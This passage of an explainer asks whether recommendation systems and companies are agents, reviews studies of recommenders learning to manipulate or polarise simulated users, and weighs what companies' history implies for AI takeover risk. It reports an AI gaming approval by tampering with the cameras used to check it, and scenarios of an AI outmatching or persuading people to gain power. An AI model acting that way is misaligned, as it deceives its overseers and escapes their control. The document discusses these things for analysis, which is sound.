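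Readers of *Superintelligence 5* had a similar argument about science. One calculated that between 1800 and 2000 the number of important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blamed poor organisation, arguing that a larger scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members discover. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, answered that the easy discoveries were gone. The first graphene experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later it took an extraordinarily difficult experiment to learn anything new. Both explanations fit the figures, and so far nobody has found a good way to test one against the other.

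Clever organisation might in principle give a company more than breadth. A reader of AISafety.info's article suggested that many people of ordinary intelligence could imitate a single, more intelligent mind if somebody arranged their work in the right way. For example, a company could have found AlphaGo's 37th move by having its staff do the program's calculations with pencil and paper. But each time AlphaGo's network assessed a position, it performed more than a billion multiplications. If 100,000 employees each did one multiplication every ten seconds without a break, a single assessment would take them more than a day, and AlphaGo made thousands of assessments for every move.

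Bostrom distinguishes between what a system can do directly and what it can do indirectly, by first building something better suited to the task. He thinks all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since any of them could eventually create the others. Ordinary companies have some of this reach too. A company's employees wrote AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, though none of them could have beaten him themselves. Miles deliberately left companies' own use of AI out of his comparison.

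## Is a platform's recommendation system an intelligent agent?

Every time someone opens a social media app, the platform must pick a few dozen posts for them out of millions. No staff could do this by hand for hundreds of millions of people, so companies use recommendation software. People who call Facebook or YouTube an artificial intelligence often mean this software. Some of them also believe it has a strategy of changing its users to make them easier to predict.

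### How software ranks a feed

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes a method that almost all large platforms share. X (2026), the platform formerly called Twitter, has published code and a description of its own version, which ranks the "For You" feed in five steps:

1. Gather candidates. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the user's past activity. It throws out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.
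2. Predict each reaction. A neural network estimates the probability that the user will like the post, reply to it, linger over it, report it and so on, for 15 reactions in all.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.
4. Add up the results to get the post's score.
5. Sort the posts by score and show the highest.

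The software makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of authors who would otherwise fill the feed and removing spam and violent posts at the end.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 5% and 4%.

Post A: 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.30

Post B: 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.45

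Post B ranks first, although people are four times as likely to like post A. The posts would tie if a comment had a weight of 5, and A would rank first if the weight were any lower. Negative weights can also change the order. If a report had a weight of −100 and B had a 0.2% chance of being reported, B's score would fall to 0.25, below A's.

The network learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company decide which reactions count and by how much. In 2018, Facebook's managers gave a significant comment 30 times the points of a like. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that in Twitter's 2023 weights, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. In its 2026 description, X says which weights are positive and which are negative, but gives no values. PPC Land's *X's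 algorithm source code drops* (2026) notes that the first release, in January, also left out the training data and the trained network. An update in May added a small trained model that outsiders can run.

X adapted the network's design from Grok-1, a language model, but the network produces 15 probabilities for each post and does not discuss or reflect on posts as a chatbot might. It scores each post independently of the other candidates, so it cannot consider how posts would fit together in a feed.

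### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In principle, one could test this by experiment. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe well because it happens to be the right size would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

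In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left only 30%. The mouse passes the test if it adapts when these conditions change. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will start heading left once it has had enough trials to notice. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it will do best by heading away from the cheese.

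If the cheese arrived no matter where the mouse stood, the mouse would have no reason to keep adjusting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese.

Whether a recommendation system counts as an agent depends on how much of it one tests. Suppose that from tomorrow angry posts make people close the app instead of replying. A trained network whose settings no longer change will keep applying the rule it learnt when angry posts drew replies, so it is not an agent by this test. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. They also say that most programs trained by trial and error are not agents once training has ended.

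X's network complicates this a little because it takes the user's recent activity as an input. If a user stops replying to angry posts, the network may predict, without any retraining, that they are less likely to reply to the next one. It is still applying the same rule to new information, but someone watching would see the feed adapt.

The answer changes if the test includes the process that trains the network. Once engineers retrain the network on the new data, it learns that angry posts no longer draw replies, and the software ranks them lower. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. By their definition, even a thermostat counts as an agent if one includes its designers, because they would have built it differently to control a cooler.

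The training process adapts only to changes that show up in its data. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same definition and adds that an agent must be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. A ranking network represents one such link, from showing a post to the user's next reaction, but it has no model of how the post affects an election or the company's advertisers.

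The company passes the test in many more situations. In 2012 YouTube's managers switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time, a change the ranking software could not have made. Cunningham says that clicks fell at first but users became more likely to keep coming back. He argues that the leaders of such companies care most about keeping users over the long run and would sacrifice a lot of engagement to do so. The switch resembles the mouse's response to the ice. YouTube gave up maximising clicks when that stopped being a good way to keep users, which suggests that clicks had only been a means.

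Companies also respond to people the ranking formula leaves out. According to Cunningham, abuse and extreme partisan posts often keep people on a platform, yet companies pay to reduce them, partly out of a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, regulators and journalists object. But companies do not always adapt quickly. Managers often give teams targets for short-term engagement because it is easier to measure, and Facebook staff had trouble changing such a target even after they knew about the damage it caused.

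### Where does the agent end?

The answer may depend on whether one includes the training process or the staff. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no answer is correct on its own. On a common account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of these conditions, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

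The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the difficulty of drawing boundaries with the example of a person feeling their way with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of X's feed around the network, or include the weights, the retraining and the engineers. Deciding whether something is the source of its own actions is also difficult. Abel and colleagues rely here on a test by Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that it can detect an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.

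Observers who want to find goals can do so even more easily. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome. Observers therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones, such as Dennett's test of whether attributing the goal is useful. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. This makes it hard to say whether a network that takes in a user's recent activity is adaptive.

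The argument is informal, and Abel and colleagues leave a proof to later work. It is convincing within its scope, but it does not make agency a matter of taste. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and police can still measure a car's speed relative to the road. Once we specify what is inside the boundary and what counts as adapting, the test of Kenton and colleagues can give a definite answer.

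A practical question also makes the choice of frame less arbitrary. An engineer who wants to know what the feed will do tonight if users suddenly change should draw the system's boundary around the network now in use. A regulator who wants to know whether the platform will find another way to hold teenagers' attention after a ban on push notifications should include the staff. The engineer who says the system will not adapt and the regulator who expects it to adapt can both be right, because they are describing different systems.

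### Do recommendation systems make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, whose textbook gave Kuipers his definition of an agent, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the best way to get clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. People with extreme views may be easier to predict, so a system could get more clicks by making its users more extreme. The software could do this without understanding politics or wanting anyone to be angry, as long as it learned that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks later.

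Whether a recommendation system can learn to change users so that they click more depends on whether its training counts later clicks or only the next one. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of clicking on a cat video and a 10% chance of clicking on a political post. Seeing the political post, however, would raise her chance of clicking on each of the next ten posts from 30% to 50%. A system that only predicts the next click shows the cat video, for an expected 3.3 clicks over all eleven posts. A system that plans ahead shows the political post, for an expected 5.1. The first system may still change her by accident, but only the second chooses posts for their effect on her later clicks.

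Programs usually acquire this foresight through reinforcement learning, in which they try different actions and learn which lead to the most reward over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) compared the two approaches in a simulation. It represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all the simulated users near the same point. The users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. At two places on the circle they also chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by leading users there.

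The researchers then measured engagement in three ways, based on how well the same posts suited users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| | Next-step system | Long-term system | Long-term system with a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement, by users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same posts, by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
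| Same posts, by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement and moved users' tastes towards the same point. By the end it was choosing posts that, on average, would not have appealed to users with their original tastes. The next-step system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-term system with a penalty for moving people away from their original or undisturbed tastes. The penalty mostly prevented the shift, but it also reduced engagement by almost 30%, which a company might not accept.

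*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which a program made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Showing users articles from the other side made them more likely to click on articles from their own. The program learnt a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan, and it did the reverse to right-wing users. In the second half, it showed them articles from their own side to get clicks. Centrists got mostly centrist articles, because nothing in the simulation could polarise them.

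Kasirzadeh and Evans define manipulation using a comparison similar to the test of agency. A system manipulates users if it would have learnt to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected their preferences. Their program meets this definition, because showing left-wing users right-wing articles would be pointless if it did not polarise them.

These results show that reinforcement learning can discover manipulation, but in both cases the researchers designed a setting in which manipulation could work. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting will have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation effect on real studies but greatly simplified it. They also found that a crude rule, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with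 whichever source had done best, did about as well as their program. This worries them, because the program kept learning to polarise people when a more innocent strategy would have done nearly as well. It also suggests that manipulation gained the program little, even in a setting that made it easy.

One proposed safeguard is to train a recommendation system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's real clicks. This is meant to remove the system's incentive to change the real person. Kenton and colleagues show that whether it does so depends on how the model is built. If engineers build it from records of past users, those records include clicks that people made after recommendations had already changed their opinions. The model's predictions, and the behaviour of a system trained on them, then partly reflect how recommendations change people. If people's opinions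 responded differently to recommendations, the system would learn to recommend different things, which is the sign of an agent trying to influence people.

### What is known about real platforms

Outsiders can't easily tell how many real recommendation systems plan over many sessions. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards training these systems for long-term engagement, with prominent research from YouTube and Meta. The formula that X published in 2026 is closer to the kind that considers only the next step, since all 15 of its predictions are about how a user will respond to a particular post, rather than, for example, whether she will be more partisan next month.

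A company's recommendation system could still change people, even if the software takes into account only the next reaction. Companies test versions of their ranking on different groups of users and tend to keep the one that retains the most users. If one set of weights happens to make people use the platform more habitually, and habitual users stay longer, the company will probably adopt it without anybody knowing why it works. The foresight would then come from the company's experiments. But this is only a possibility, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

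*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies which found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. Many of those viewers were probably looking for such videos already. These findings cast doubt on the earlier, widespread belief that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" towards ever more extreme videos. Recommendations may still change some people, but one cannot infer this from the fact that people with extreme views watch extreme videos.

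### Experiments with real feeds

Changing some people's feeds and leaving the rest alone is the best way to separate what the software does from what users choose. During the 2020 US election, Andy Guess of Princeton University and colleagues gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Cunningham reports that over three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of political content rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

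The chronological feed did not significantly change how polarised people were. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news service, reports that this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. People learned less about the news, and their political attitudes did not change significantly. A commentary in *Science*, quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023), concluded that the changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge".

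This is good evidence that switching one person to a chronological feed for three months does little to their politics, but much weaker evidence about how ranking has affected politics as a whole. Milli and colleagues point out that such an experiment leaves everyone else's feed alone, so politicians and publishers have no reason to change what they post. The Polish party that turned to negative posts after Facebook's change in 2018 would have kept writing them, and people with chronological feeds would have kept seeing them.

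To study the posts themselves, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference that the ranking made, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets usually vary.

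| | Ranked feed compared with the newest tweets |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets and did badly at picking political tweets that people said they wanted. But Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. At least for politics, what holds people's attention evidently differs from what they would choose on reflection.

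Asking people what they want is only a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger. But most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also measured their feelings right after each tweet, so it does not show whether the effects last.

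Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, re-ordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then showed some volunteers more of these posts than usual and others fewer. This changed how the volunteers felt about the other party.

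This is compatible with the results from 2020. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it brought more political content but less incivility, which might push people's feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the factor they most suspected of doing harm. They also worked on a different platform, in a different year, and for only ten days. The experiments suggest that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but that turning off the ranking is a poor way to improve those feelings.

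### Why effects do not prove intelligence

A feed can have large effects on people without being an agent. A chronological feed increased the political content that people saw on Facebook by 15%, and nobody would call a list sorted by date an agent. The angry tweets therefore don't by themselves show that the recommendation system knows how to provoke people. The language model in the experiment on X altered people's feelings, but the researchers had decided which posts to move and why.

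Cunningham shows how a feed can fill up with falsehoods even if the software doesn't assess whether headlines are true. Suppose honest publishers pick the most clickable of their true headlines, while dishonest ones pick the most clickable headlines they can invent. The dishonest publishers have more to choose from, so the headlines that get the most clicks will be false unusually often. Software that sorts by predicted clicks will put those headlines at the top, although only the publishers are acting strategically.

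Some of the results do show how well the software performs its task. Cunningham describes an internal Facebook experiment in 2018 that switched off most of the ranking for some users. After ten days, their "meaningful social interactions" had fallen by about 20%, while their time on Facebook had fallen by only 3%, though it was still declining. The ranking was much better at raising the number in its formula than at raising time spent. This is evidence of efficiency at one task, but it shows little about what else the software could do.

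Evidence of agency would require the kind of comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. Researchers would train one version of a system on real users, and another in a setting where recommendations had no effect on what people wanted later. If both versions made the same recommendations, any change in users would be a side effect. If they differed, the real system would be exploiting its influence on people. A platform could attempt this with simulated users built from its own records, but outsiders rarely have enough data. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared the effects of different feeds, so they did not test whether the systems exploit their influence. The finding that chronological feeds did not reduce polarisation is not evidence against agency either, because an agent can try to change people and fail, or have no reason to polarise them.

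Even a clear case of manipulation would not settle whether a recommendation system was intelligent. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a program identified which side users were on, made them more partisan and gained more reward as a result. It did what a clever propagandist might do, but with one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each choice leads to in each situation. All it could do was recommend three kinds of article. The program was an agent with a narrow goal and an extremely narrow ability, but it would still have been harmful if its users had been real.

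## What does the record of companies show about the risk from AI?

People draw conflicting lessons about AI from the history of companies. Some conclude that we should worry about companies instead of runaway machines. Others reason that because companies have not destroyed humanity, the argument that AI could do so must contain a mistake. Some researchers hope that long practice at controlling companies can help people control AI.

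### Are companies the real danger?

In his 2017 talk, Stross called companies "slow AIs" and wanted to use their history to predict how the newer kind would behave. He dated the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain first let anyone register a company for a fee. Before 1844, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

Stross argued that every company has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or making electric cars, and a second goal of bringing in revenue. Without revenue, it will go bust or a bigger company will buy it. Companies usually earn money by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they try to change the world around them so that they earn money anyway. His example is the car, which brought filling stations and pipelines, but also jaywalking laws, suburban sprawl and an army in Iraq.

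This pressure on companies is real, but it does not make them maximisers. Stross compared revenue to breathing, and mammals need to breathe, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible. The American retail chains that lose millions of dollars a year through uniform pricing are in no danger of going out of business.

Stross's reasons for dismissing self-improving AI had little to do with companies. He thought the idea resembled Christianity too closely, and that nobody would want a machine with a human-like mind because it would spend the day watching the Super Bowl. Neither reason is strong, because a prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true, and developers can want a machine that does people's work without wanting one that shares their tastes. He also saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon, but he was judging the technology of 2017.

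Chiang's essay, published the same month, explained technologists' fear of AI as projection, in which people attribute to others what they would rather not see in themselves. Boing Boing (2017) reports that Stross shares this view. Chiang noticed that the AI in the disaster stories grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and answers to nobody, which is what many start-ups hope to do. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things". Uber persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang thought billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves. He did not accuse them of inventing the danger to divert attention from their companies. Zuckerberg would then have been giving the loudest warnings, he reasoned, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI.

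Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that a resemblance between two things is not evidence against the existence of either. Stars resemble fusion power plants for good physical reasons, but that doesn't mean engineers will never build a fusion power plant. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also warned against amateur diagnoses of projection. In his example, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, and a listener decides that she is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander added that Chiang was wrong about where the fear came from, because Bostrom was a professor at Oxford, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers had endorsed the worry before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

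If Chiang were right about every one of those tycoons, we should give their testimony less weight, but we could still assess arguments that do not depend on it. One such argument is that an agent with almost any goal has some use for money and computing power, and some reason to avoid being switched off. Chiang's claim about projection does not address this argument, although his claim that a really clever AI would have the insight to reconsider its goal at least does.

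Chiang also wrote that "superintelligence" is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a benevolent genie or a mathematician that only proves theorems. Alexander's readers answered that if it could take any form, we have no reason to assume most of them are safe. A harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory would not stop another from building something worse.

Häggström agreed with Alexander. In *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018), he summarised Chiang as arguing that only capitalism is dangerous, because only capitalism exists so far, and called this a non sequitur. Arbital calls it "derailing" to say that companies are the real danger without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely.

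Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. They said Chiang was writing about capitalism and used the billionaires' fear of AI to make them look at their own companies. This is fair to most of the essay, which ends by asking companies to behave better than the AIs the billionaires fear. But Chiang also made a brief forecast about AI, with little support. He wrote that sincere fears of AI need not "reflect a real threat", and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon worried him far more. His evidence about AI was mainly that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, were no use for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs.

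Chiang later argued the case more directly. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an essay in which he attacks the idea of an intelligence explosion, where programs keep designing better versions of themselves. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes the podcast interview, in which he said that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". In another essay, excerpted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, he imagines an AI that obeys people completely and keeps checking that it has understood them. He argued that companies could still use it to make people's lives worse, and that it could do as much harm as the consulting firm McKinsey. This is a better argument than the one about projection because it identifies a danger that would remain even if every AI did as it was told, though it gives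 no reason to think that every AI will.

Some AI experts share Chiang's priorities. A respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI. But experts do not agree on one main danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while centralisation of power got 23.5% and dangerous capabilities 21.6%.

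Both fears can also apply to the same event. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the most likely builders of a very powerful AI are companies that aim mainly to make money. If such a system escaped control while trying to increase its maker's revenue, it would be odd to ask whether the company or the AI had been the real danger.

### The same argument with "company" in place of "AI"

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses companies to test the reasoning behind the fear of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She sets out the usual argument in three steps:

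1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, a typical one will pursue goals, because that makes it useful.
2. The outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, because it is hard to find a safe goal and hard to give a system the goal one has chosen.
3. Such systems could take control of the future from people, either suddenly or by slowly accumulating power and resources.

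Grace then replaces the AI systems in the argument with companies. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that covers everything people value, and a company that cares only about revenue may serve its customers for years before it has enough influence to harm society openly. Companies have far more resources than individuals and can achieve things no individual can. The same reasoning therefore implies that companies are about to take control of the future from humans. Grace thinks this reflects real problems with companies, but notes that people do not generally consider those problems an existential threat.

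Philosophers say that an argument like this proves too much. Someone who argues that everything made of iron must sink, because iron is denser than water, has to explain ships. Lumps of iron still sink, but the argument left out the effect of shape. Grace thinks the argument about AI needs a similar correction. Perhaps companies are safe because they consist of people who can rein them in, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. If so, anyone making the argument has to state these conditions and show that AI will be different. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

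The record of companies is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If companies had posed a 1% risk of ending humanity every year since 1844, people would have had only about a 16% chance of reaching 2026, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But with a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would have been about 83%, so our survival is little evidence against a risk of that size.

### Why companies are easier to restrain

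Arbital lists several differences between companies and a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips. One is that people inside a company can refuse. It says that tobacco companies have treated outsiders psychopathically, but that their employees would object to being turned into paperclips. Another is that executives have their own interests. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get much of the benefit, but the people who arranged the killing would risk prison.

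Companies also have rivals of equal strength, because other companies, governments, suppliers and the public are made up of people who think as fast and as well as a company's own staff. A company also has little ability to redesign the minds it depends on, so it rarely gets far ahead of everyone who might restrain it.

Arbital suggests that an AI could get much further ahead. It might rewrite its own algorithms, run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and solve problems that require one very large mind instead of many small ones. If the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next, and its system starts to think a hundred times as fast as its developers, the system will have the equivalent of nearly 17 years of thinking before the rival catches up. It may then be able to overpower people and so have no need to bargain with them.

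These differences explain why companies have been controllable, but much of what Arbital says about AI depends on how much a system gains by improving itself and on whether one project gets far ahead of the others. Grace doubts that slightly superhuman intelligence would be enough. She compares a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water with an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from what other people have discovered and shared. Similarly, the first atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people years of work, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would be an exceptional colleague, but far less capable than a whole society.

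Defenders of the original argument can reply that developers will keep building systems beyond that level, because people want things that are extremely hard to achieve, such as a cure for every disease or victory in an election where the other side also uses AI. At some point, one of these systems will be able to overpower humanity. A company has no comparable way to grow, because it employs a small fraction of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them gets harder as it expands.

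People may still be able to defend themselves, because their tools improve too. In the 1530s, 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca empire, and a much smaller force with modern weapons could probably defeat an army of that time. Yet no soldier today can take over even a small city alone, because other people also have modern weapons. Similarly, people may have their own AI systems to monitor dangerous ones. This would help only if the monitoring systems did not side with the dangerous ones.

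Grace also questions whether AI systems will pursue their goals consistently enough to be dangerous. She imagines a series of thermostats, from one that only switches a heater on and off, to one that also controls the windows, to one that upgrades your house, pays for research and builds a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Real AI systems might resemble the simpler thermostats. An AI working for Walmart could make plans and study competitors as a good executive would, without inventing nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue success in unforeseen ways, and they might want the same from AI. Grace adds that taking over the world is usually an absurdly wasteful way to reach a goal. An AI trying to raise Amazon's market share might persuade people to buy far too much, but it might never find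 that murder was its best strategy.

This is plausible for goals that familiar methods can achieve. But a system that does something nobody has done before must, almost by definition, find a method nobody has used, and its developers may not recognise the dangerous steps in advance.

### The premises that the argument needs

The original argument about AI leads to the same conclusion about companies unless it includes further premises that are false of companies. Each of those premises might also turn out to be false of AI.

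| Premise to add | Why it is false of companies | Why it might be false of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system can outmatch everyone who might restrain it, including governments | Its rivals and regulators are as clever as its own staff | People may have equally capable AI on their side |
| It pursues its goal consistently, even by methods nobody foresaw | Managers, staff and owners want different things | Buyers may prefer systems that stick to familiar methods |
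| It can act without the help of people who would refuse | Employees do the work, and they want to live | It may depend on people for electricity, chips and access |
| It is willing to sacrifice what people need to survive | Its owners and managers need the same things | Training may give it goals close enough to ours |

The first premise matters most because it can make the third true. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the view that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, for instance by refusing to give it weapons or to automate the whole economy. They agree that decisions made before anyone builds a superintelligence could help. They are much less confident about later ones, because a system far better than humans at planning and persuasion could probably earn money and talk people into giving it what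 it needed. A less capable AI would still need people's cooperation, but companies that replace their staff with AI leave fewer people who could refuse.

On the last premise, Grace compares learning human values with learning human faces. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but a program trained on photographs hardly ever does. She suspects that a system trained on many examples of what people value would also make only small mistakes. One objection is that the dangerous mistakes may occur only in unusual situations. A system that learns what earns people's approval, rather than what they value, will usually do what they want, so nobody would notice the difference in ordinary circumstances. But it may also discover that it can earn the same approval by tampering with the cameras they use to check its work.

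### Governments are a harder test

The governments of the United States and China are far stronger than any company, so they are a better comparison than companies for an AI that nobody else can easily restrain.

The record of companies is also partly a result of government control. Governments do not allow companies to keep nuclear weapons, which some companies would plausibly have kept if they could. At the start of the nineteenth century, the East India Company had a private army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. The British government took over from it in 1858. Today's companies are relatively easy to control partly because governments are stronger than they are, but there might be nothing stronger than a superintelligent AI to control it.

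The record of governments is much less comforting. Several have built nuclear arsenals and have come close to using them by mistake more than once. Others have seized enormous power over their own people and killed millions. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) extends the idea of slow AI to markets and state bureaucracies. It mentions the bureaucracy that administered the Holocaust and the "body count" metrics of the Vietnam War.

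These cases also complicate Arbital's point about people who can refuse. People can be relied on to resist their own destruction, but they resist the destruction of others much less reliably. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. But the Holocaust needed the cooperation of many officials and railwaymen, and most of them cooperated.

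The evidence is mixed. No government has ruled everybody, none has lasted for ever, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some governments also answer to voters, which makes them a poor model of an agent that cares nothing for people. Still, anyone who takes comfort from the history of powerful organisations has to include governments in it. With governments included, that history shows that people have survived such organisations so far, but have sometimes suffered terrible harm.

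### What companies can teach us about aligning AI

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals that people intend. Owners have a similar problem with managers, and society has one with companies. The commenter who thought Arbital assumed too much about superintelligence wrote in the same discussion that people think about AI better when they imagine an "idealized corporation" than when they imagine an idealised human, though neither is a very good model. The commenter expected many solutions to AI alignment to work for organisations as well, and thought that a good proposal for organisations would be worth studying for AI.

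People who picture an AI as a brilliant human tend to expect it to feel boredom, pride or pity. A company has no such feelings about its goal, and like software, it can work in many places at once and replace almost any of its parts. But when we picture a company, we usually picture people in it, and those people do a lot of unnoticed work. If a board tells a factory to cut costs no matter what, the manager knows that she should still pay for the fire alarms. Language models have picked up some of this common sense, so the comparison with a human partly applies to them too.

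*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares the goal that designers give an AI with a contract, which can never cover every situation. Suppose a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The designers never mentioned vases, so the robot knocks it over if going round would lose it points. A human worker on the same terms would walk round the vase, because she knows that her employer would be furious and that a court could read a duty of care into her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts work largely because law and custom fill such gaps, and that AI systems will need to learn to fill them in the same way.

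Economists have other partial remedies. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only part of a job is measurable, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a flat salary can work better than a bonus. Wells Fargo could have saved billions of dollars by following this advice. The equivalent for AI would be to avoid pushing a system to raise its metric as far as it can.

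Knowing the unwritten terms is not enough, though. The clerks at Wells Fargo who opened accounts without customers' agreement knew that they should have it. An AI could likewise understand exactly what people want and do something else.

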